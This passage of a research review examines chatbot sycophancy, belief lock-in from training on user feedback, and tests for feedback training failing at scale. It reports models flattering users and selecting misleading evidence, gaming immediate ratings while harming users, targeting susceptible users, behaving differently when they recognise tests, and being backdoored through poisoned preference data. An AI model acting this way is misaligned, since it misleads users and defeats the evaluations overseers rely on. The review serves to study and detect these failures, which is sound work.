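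Flattery may also weaken the influence of other people, who could correct a mistaken belief. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and they expected that it would take more effort for a friend or relative to understand them. Both effects were small. Over three weeks, people with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as those close to them, although they spent no less time with others. In Chandra and colleagues' terms, such a user gets a growing share of their evidence from the chatbot.

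Some users notice the flattery and work around it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users described giving ChatGPT deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object, asking the same question with a different slant, pretending to be someone else, and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots or with books. Some then gave ChatGPT a more critical persona.

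These tests can tell an echo from evidence because they check whether the answer changes with the user's opinion. But the study can't show how many users notice flattery, because people who post about it have already noticed it. Some users wanted the affirmation, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation. When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels for the three-week trial's researchers, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

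### The lock-in hypothesis

A chatbot's influence on one user can spread to others if developers train the next model on what users write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change, a state called lock-in.

Recommender systems have raised similar worries, but reviews have reached no firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues cite some experiments that found echo chambers in recommended content and others that did not. A recommender adapts to each person, so it could divide people into many small echo chambers, whereas a language model that learns from everyone could draw them all into one.

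In one formal model, a group of people and one AI estimate an unknown number. In every round, each of them makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI also combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The AI then learns the overconfident result and repeats it in the next broadcast.

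The model tracks how precise each belief claims to be, which measures how much evidence seems to support it:

$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

Here $q$ is the claimed precision of each agent's overall belief, $p$ is the precision that comes from its own measurements, and the matrix $W$ records how much each agent trusts the others. Suppose there are $N$ agents including the AI, the AI gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A belief that travels from the people to the AI and back then returns with its weight multiplied by

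$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2.$$

If the number of people, multiplied by the weight each gives the AI's beliefs and the weight the AI gives each of theirs, is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth; if it is greater than 1, they almost certainly never do. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so ten trips around the loop multiply the weight of an old belief about a million times. New measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so they soon hardly count. In a group this size, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 to keep people from reaching the truth. With one person and one AI, the product of the two weights must itself exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other more than itself.

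The theorem shows that the group stops learning, but not that its final belief is far from the truth. Measurements in the model are unbiased and independent, and the group's belief settles close to the average of its early measurements. With 100 people, the error of that average is typically a tenth of one person's error, or less. A serious collective mistake would require many people to start with errors in the same direction. Such shared errors are common in real life, but the model doesn't include them.

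The low threshold also depends on how trust changes with group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI does the same and gives each of the $N-1$ people a weight of $1/(N-1)$, the product is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in then happens only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence, regardless of group size.

### Simulated debates and real chat logs

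To see whether beliefs expressed in words behave the same way, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. Each agent held an opinion on a controversial topic taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy of the model acted as an expert authority, but it learned its views only from the agents. In each round, the authority summarised the group's opinions and the agents updated theirs.

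Opinions on all four topics narrowed and moved towards one extreme, about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, two opposed camps had merged into one after 200 rounds. A loop can therefore produce convergence, but this set-up made it likely because the agents were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence. Every participant was GPT-4.1-Nano, so a slight bias in that model could also explain which extreme the opinions moved towards.

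The researchers then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a free website over a year. They extracted more than five million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their diversity measure asks how far up the tree two random concepts from users' messages meet:

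$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T| / |T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch that contains both concepts. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 1 if the smallest branch containing each pair is the whole tree, 0.5 if that branch always has 100 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. The better evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new model version. At all three switches that could be tested, the trend in diversity bent downwards. In an analysis of the most active 1% of users that controlled for who the users were, all six diversity measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not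 one of them ($p = 0.07$).

Several other explanations could account for these declines:

- **New behaviour.** A new version may differ in its abilities, tone or refusals, and users may adapt to those changes. The lock-in hypothesis requires the decline to come from what the model learned from users, but a version switch changes everything at once.
- **Different uses.** People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. Qiu and colleagues consider this for the opposite trends in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but doubt that it explains the large difference in value-related concepts.
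- **Outside events.** An election or a war can concentrate conversation on a few topics. The method assumes that such influences change smoothly around each switch, and the researchers warn that this may not hold for data collected over time. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap.
- **Topics instead of beliefs.** The measure records what people mention. Users who argue about the same law from opposite sides would score as less diverse than users who agree with one another about many different laws.

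Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say that AI companies are well placed to run randomised trials. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some users.

### How a small bias grows

Laboratory work had already shown that people and a model can amplify each other's bias. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether the faces in a group looked more sad or more happy on average. People chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more biased.

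An algorithm can exaggerate a bias in its training data simply by maximizing its accuracy on that data. If the faces gave it no usable information and 53% of the labels were "sad", its most accurate strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. Interacting with other people didn't amplify participants' bias in the same way, and interacting with an accurate algorithm made participants more accurate.

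Qiu and colleagues object that simple judgements about images don't represent real use. The experiment also covered only one pass through the feedback loop, since the researchers didn't retrain the algorithm on judgements from the people it had influenced. Later work has used real conversations but still tends to study half of the loop at a time. Cheng and colleagues measured how models affect people, while the WildChat analysis looked for the effect of training models on their users' messages.

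### When conversation corrects false beliefs

Talking to an AI can also move people towards the truth. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo. The model then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

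This chatbot had instructions to persuade people that they were wrong, which is the opposite of trying to please them. A follow-up paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), tested GPT-4o arguing for and against a conspiracy theory with people who were undecided about it. GPT-4o was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it, and people rated it more highly when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote false beliefs. A chatbot's ability to answer a person's own reasons therefore doesn't by itself favour the truth.

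The benefit of accurate information seems to conflict with Chandra and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can mislead with true statements. The difference may depend on how much true but misleading evidence is available. In their model, 40% of true facts support the false belief. If only 10% did, a chatbot could find a fact to support the false belief 19% of the time when choosing from two facts, and 88% of the time when choosing from 20. Requiring a chatbot to be accurate should therefore work well for an invented conspiracy with little real evidence behind it, and less well for a disputed medical question with thousands of published studies.

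Whether a chatbot corrects or reinforces a single user's view depends mainly on whether it would have presented the same evidence if the user had held the opposite view. A developer can test this by giving a model the same question from users with opposing opinions and comparing which facts it selects. Users are also safer if they keep consulting other sources. Training on immediate approval makes both balanced evidence and the use of other sources less likely, because people in these experiments tended to prefer the chatbot that agreed with them.

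Across a population, the model also needs information that doesn't come from its users, such as measurements, experiments and checked facts. Qiu and colleagues list several forces that could prevent lock-in, including abilities learned independently of people and people's own fact-checking. In their formal model, however, a steady supply of new measurements isn't enough to prevent lock-in once the feedback loop amplifies old beliefs. The developer also has to give less weight to opinions that users got from the model, which requires knowing what those users believed before they asked.

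## Tests that would show a feedback method failing at scale

A feedback method can work in a small trial and fail in a large product. It fails at scale if results on an independent check get worse as some quantity grows, while the feedback signal holds steady or rises. The quantities that matter most are the strength of optimisation, the model's capability, the number of users and the number of rounds of retraining. A good test varies one of them and holds the others fixed.

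If the feedback signal falls along with the outside check, the developer can see the problem in its own numbers. The tests below are for failures that don't show up in those numbers.

Developers should set the decision rule before they see any results. Suppose a developer would accept a drop in accuracy of at most 2 percentage points. It estimates the change in accuracy as the chosen quantity grows, with a 95% confidence interval. If the feedback signal has stayed level or risen, an interval from −7 to −3 shows failure, because the whole interval is below −2. An interval from −1.8 to −0.2 is evidence against failure. An interval from −5 to −1 is inconclusive because it includes −2, so the developer would need more data. When accuracy is near 80%, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 1 percentage point takes about 12,300 independent answers from each version.

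### Stronger optimisation

The basic test compares the reward with an outside check, such as hidden tests for code, as optimisation gets stronger. The developer saves the policy at several KL divergences chosen in advance and scores each version both ways. The developer also trains a control model for just as long on correct answers or independent ratings. If the outside score falls only for the model trained on feedback, the feedback is the likely cause. If it falls for both models, the training itself may be causing the decline.

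The signal can also rise without any effect on the outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects. The outcome got no worse, so this isn't failure at scale.

Testing with best-of-$n$ sampling takes less compute because it needs no training. Its KL divergence is about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to test a preference model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts, in which users sought confirmation of a doubtful belief or asked the model to make a personal decision for them. Selecting the responses that the preference model scored highest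 did not much change the share of disempowering responses.

That result is evidence against failure, but only over a small range of divergence. Choosing among 32 responses gives a divergence of 2.5, whereas Aouad and colleagues reached 8.0 by choosing among up to 8,192. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

Comparing a pair of training runs can isolate the effect of one part of the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained some models on rules for values such as supportiveness and others on rules against them. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. A test that stopped early would have missed most of the effect, and the gap was still growing when training ended.

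Coherence signals are best tested on questions where the model's majority answer is wrong. A developer can find these by sampling the model 32 times on each question in a labelled set. The developer then mixes them with ordinary questions, trains one copy of the model on the majority answers and another on the true answers, and tests both on fresh questions of the same kinds. The method would be failing if the copy trained on majority answers became more consistent but less accurate. Some majority answers will be wrong only by chance, so the developer also has to resample the original model and subtract the corrections that appear without training. If training stops early, the test may miss the collapse that can follow initial gains.

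### Rating again after the consequences

A user's later rating can serve as an outside check on their first one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that immediate ratings reward a model for raising users' expectations. For example, a shopper who is falsely told that a television has the right resolution is satisfied until it arrives.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation collects the rating after simulating the consequences. A simulated user talks to a shopping chatbot and decides whether to buy, another model generates the outcome, and an evaluator then rates the chatbot. The outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot can't get a better rating by exaggerating.

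The researchers measured true utility separately from satisfaction. Buying an unsuitable item scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable item scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. As they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings, satisfaction kept rising while true utility fell below zero. This meets the definition of failure at scale, where scale is the amount of optimisation. A larger Llama model provided the ratings in place of human raters.

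Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot, and those who bought an item learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
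| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test on first ratings would have found no difference between the chatbots. With about 100 people using each, the 0.05 gap in first ratings is roughly a third of its standard error, while the gap in second ratings is more than five times its standard error.

The purchases were imaginary, and the researchers chose what each shopper needed. In a real product, the developer could pick users at random and ask them a week later how the advice had turned out. The method would fail if first ratings did not fall from one version to the next but the ratings given a week later fell by more than the agreed margin. Many users won't answer, so the developer would also need to compare response rates between versions.

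Later ratings help only if people discover what went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined thumbs ratings from Claude users. Conversations in which people appeared to have acted against their own values, often with signs of regret, received a lower share of thumbs-up than average, while those in which people appeared to have adopted a false belief received a higher share. A second rating would catch the unsuitable television, but a user who still believes a conspiracy theory would probably approve of the chatbot again, so someone has to check the belief itself.

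### Twin prompts for more capable models

More capable models may be better at detecting which users will reward a bad answer. To test this, a developer can train models of several sizes on the same feedback and give each one pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's traits or stated opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, pairs a multiple-choice question with the same question from a user who says they like a wrong option.

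The test measures the gap between the twins in false or harmful answers. The method fails if this gap widens with model size by more than the margin while ratings do not fall. If the confidence interval for the gap stays below the margin at every size, the result is evidence against failure. The closest existing test, by Eshuijs and colleagues, found that larger models targeted susceptible users less in one setting and more in two others, so testing a single setting isn't enough.

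Small differences between the twins can distort the result:

- **Added text.** Any profile makes the prompt longer. A third version with someone else's profile, as in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, controls for this.
- **Tone.** Without any profile, the 14 models in that study agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it. If one twin sounds more stubborn, tone may explain the gap.
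- **Format.** *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models were 2.4 times as sycophantic on science questions, and 1.6 times on moral ones, when information about the user came as extracted memories instead of chat history. The test should use the same format as the product.

### Models that recognise tests

A gap that shrinks as models grow may be misleading, because larger models are also better at recognising tests, according to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

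Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Recognising a test does not always change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

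OpenAI's remedy is to simulate deployment. It gives the new model the opening of a real conversation and has it write the next reply. On three measures of whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, scores for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Other developers also compare tests with real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model says it is being tested at similar rates in both, except on tests that try to trick it into breaking its rules.

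The simulations also help predict how behaviour changes between successive GPT-5 releases. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. However, for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same.

The simulation underestimated problems with emotional reliance, an error that matters particularly for feedback training. It predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would show such a problem, down from 12.6 for the previous model, but the actual rate was 32.1. The cause is unclear, though the team traced many of its largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users respond to a new model over weeks.

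### How many conversations to sample

As a product gains users, a rare harm can affect many people and still be missing from every test. If a share $p$ of conversations is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

If a model targets 2% of its users and 80% of those users' conversations are harmful, $p$ is 0.016 and 186 random conversations are enough. The table compares this rate with two that Sharma, McCain and colleagues measured in 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, and with the rate of a much rarer harm.

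| Harm | Share of conversations | Sample for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Model targets 2% of users, as above | 1.6% | 186 |
| Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | about 3,900 |
| User appears to have acted against their own values | 0.018% | about 16,600 |
| One conversation in 100,000 | 0.001% | about 300,000 |

These figures assume that each conversation comes from a different user. If 186 conversations came from only 19 people, the chance that at least one person was in the targeted 2% would be about 32%.

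They also assume that the sample includes whatever triggers the harm. A benchmark without user histories may contain no harmful conversations, however large it is, so a model that targets 2% of its users can look safe on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this with one such model.

A developer who knows the cue that identifies targets can sample far fewer conversations. If half of the users in some group are targets, six conversations from that group give a 95% chance of finding harm. But the cue may be a trait nobody would think to check, such as a favourite colour, so random sampling is still necessary.

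One harmful conversation is weak evidence of how common the harm is. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's team required at least ten examples of a new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. A misbehaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds, for which the chance of missing at least one is below 5%. This assumes that its auditors notice every kind that appears at least ten times.

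Repeating each prompt can reveal risks too rare to appear in a single reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to larger sets. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces harm once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 once in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 will produce harm about once in 60 attempts.

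When researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of dangerous misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so it can't correct for user histories missing from the test prompts.

### Planting dishonest raters

More users could dilute dishonest ratings or merely make them harder to find. A developer can test which happens by planting dishonest ratings in its own data. In one set of runs, it adds 250 of them to 10,000, 100,000 and a million honest ratings. In another, it keeps dishonest ratings at 1% of the total. It also does a control run at each size with no dishonest ratings.

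The test measures how often the finished model repeats the planted claim in open answers. If 250 planted ratings work equally well however many honest ratings there are, a larger user base offers no protection and the method fails at scale. If their effect disappears as honest ratings accumulate, dilution works, at least while attackers remain few. The developer should plant both an obscure claim and a familiar one, since dilution may work only against the familiar one. Only the developer can run this test with the product's real filters and reward model.

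Results from a single dataset can't distinguish between these possibilities. *SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data planted a hidden behaviour and flipping 0.3% of labels manipulated a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) also describes an effect that depends on the percentage of poisoned data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) contrasts successful experiments like these with a theoretical analysis suggesting that an attacker may need to add a lot of data.

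### Judges that miss subtle harm

Nobody can read 300,000 conversations by hand, so most of these tests rely on an AI judge. If the judge catches only half of the harmful conversations, the test needs twice as large a sample. False alarms can be a bigger problem, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will produce about 3,000 false alarms in a sample of 300,000 that contains three harmful ones.

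A grader's consistent errors matter less when a developer compares two versions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched experts on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples. Its 7% error rate is larger than the effect they found in training, but errors that are equally common in both versions largely cancel out.

However, training can make harm harder to detect, and then the judge's errors don't cancel out when versions are compared. Suppose harmful replies rise from 2% to 3% while the share that the judge catches falls from 80% to 40%. The judge now flags 1.2% of replies instead of 1.6%, so the product appears safer. To guard against this, people can review a random sample of unflagged conversations from each version. The judge should also differ from any the developer used to filter the training data.

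*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested how much a judge misses when it reads only the transcript. The researchers scored judges by how often they rated a random bad example as more suspicious than a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. An outside judge averaged 0.828. An observer trained within the same model, with access to its internal activity, averaged 0.907, and one of its largest gains was on sycophancy. When both reasoned before answering, they scored about the same.

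The sycophancy test measured whether the model had shifted its answer towards the user's view. A single transcript can't directly show this because it doesn't include what the model would have told someone else. A twin prompt, which puts the same question as if from a different user, supplies that comparison. Twin prompts therefore help a judge detect subtle harm even when the judge is no better at judging.

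### Keeping one group of users out of the loop

Both the model and its users can change over several rounds of retraining, and ordinary A/B tests are poorly suited to measuring these changes. They often last only days and report averages, and they may count the same reactions that training rewards, as OpenAI's test of HH did.

The two versions in an A/B test may also train on pooled data from both groups of users. The old version then picks up some of the new one's effects, which makes the difference between them misleading. Brennan, Lin and Peng (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias and found it in a large live test of a recommender. Separating the data reduces the bias but leaves each version with less to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete separation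 is often infeasible.

A chatbot developer could divide its users into two groups by community, so that people in different groups rarely influence one another. The first group uses a model that learns from that group's ratings. The second group uses a model that the developer retrains equally often, but on independent ratings and never on the group's own reactions. After each round of training, people from both groups rate both models without knowing which is which. The developer also checks the models' accuracy and asks users factual questions about what they have discussed with them.

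If both groups prefer the first model while its results on the outside check worsen, that model has probably learned to exploit ratings. If only the first group prefers it, the users have probably changed too. That change could be harmless, since they may have learned to use the model well.

The rule might compare the two models after six rounds. The method fails if the first model's ratings have held steady or risen while its score on the outside check has fallen more than 2 points behind the second model's. A loss of half a point per round would go unnoticed in a one-round test but would add up to 3 points after six. If the whole confidence interval for the difference in outside scores is above −2 points, the result is evidence against failure over that period.

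Records from a live product can't replace the second group. Sharma, McCain and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of interactions that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The researchers could not attribute the rise to any one cause, because the models had changed, the people leaving ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

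Simulated users make repeated retraining much cheaper. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) continuously updated a model on feedback from simulated users who were friendly and accepted refusals. As the title indicates, misalignment can build up gradually even when the feedback seems harmless. The simulator was frozen, so this kind of test shows how a model changes but not how people change with it.

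Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more so. With real users, sycophancy on either side encouraged it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. *FIGS* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, since changing the simulator hardly affected three models' sycophancy rates (one stayed between 38% and 42%). But failures on its other measure rose steeply with stronger simulators, and agreement between simulators doesn't show that any of them resembles a person.

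### When nobody agrees on the outcome

Help with shopping is easy to score when a researcher has decided what the shopper needs, but advice about a marriage is harder to score because one person may value candour and another peace at home. Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't observe users' values in most transcripts, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort those values.

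Results from independent raters can depend on who the raters are. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable response by 7.8 points when stakes were low and 16.3 points when they were high. Among the crowdworkers who rated HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about how higher stakes affect the preference for agreement, depending on which group it consulted.

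Developers can still test narrower claims. They can check whether a user understood the main risk of a decision without judging whether the decision was wise. They can also ask users at the start what result they would regret, then ask later whether it happened. If two reasonable measures disagree, developers should record the test as inconclusive instead of choosing the more favorable measure.

### Tests run by late 2026

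Researchers have run some version of most of these tests, but usually with small models, simulated users or a single round of training.

| Test | Closest test so far | What is missing | Needs a developer's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal against outside check | Laboratory curves, mostly with a model as final judge | Users' ratings of their own conversations | Yes, for real ratings |
| Delayed ratings | Imaginary shopping with 200 people | Real decisions, weeks later | Partly |
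| Twin prompts | Invented users | Real user histories | Yes |
| Random sampling | More than a million conversations each from Claude and ChatGPT | Samples that follow the same users over time | Yes |
| Planted raters | Small open models | A product's filters and full training process | Yes |
| Wrong-majority questions | Small models, mostly in mathematics | Larger models and longer training | No, if the model is open |
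| Group kept out of the loop | Recommenders and simulated users | A chatbot retrained repeatedly on real ratings | Yes |

Outside researchers can make some progress with public data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated their simulations with the public WildChat conversations. Their estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 when they used recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better. This method is useful for comparing companies, but it can't show what happens when a company trains on its users' ratings.

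To run these tests, researchers need to know which ratings entered training and be able to give different users different models. Companies could run tests designed by outsiders and publish only the totals, without releasing anyone's conversations. They could also register the margins and sample sizes beforehand, as OpenAI's team did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4.
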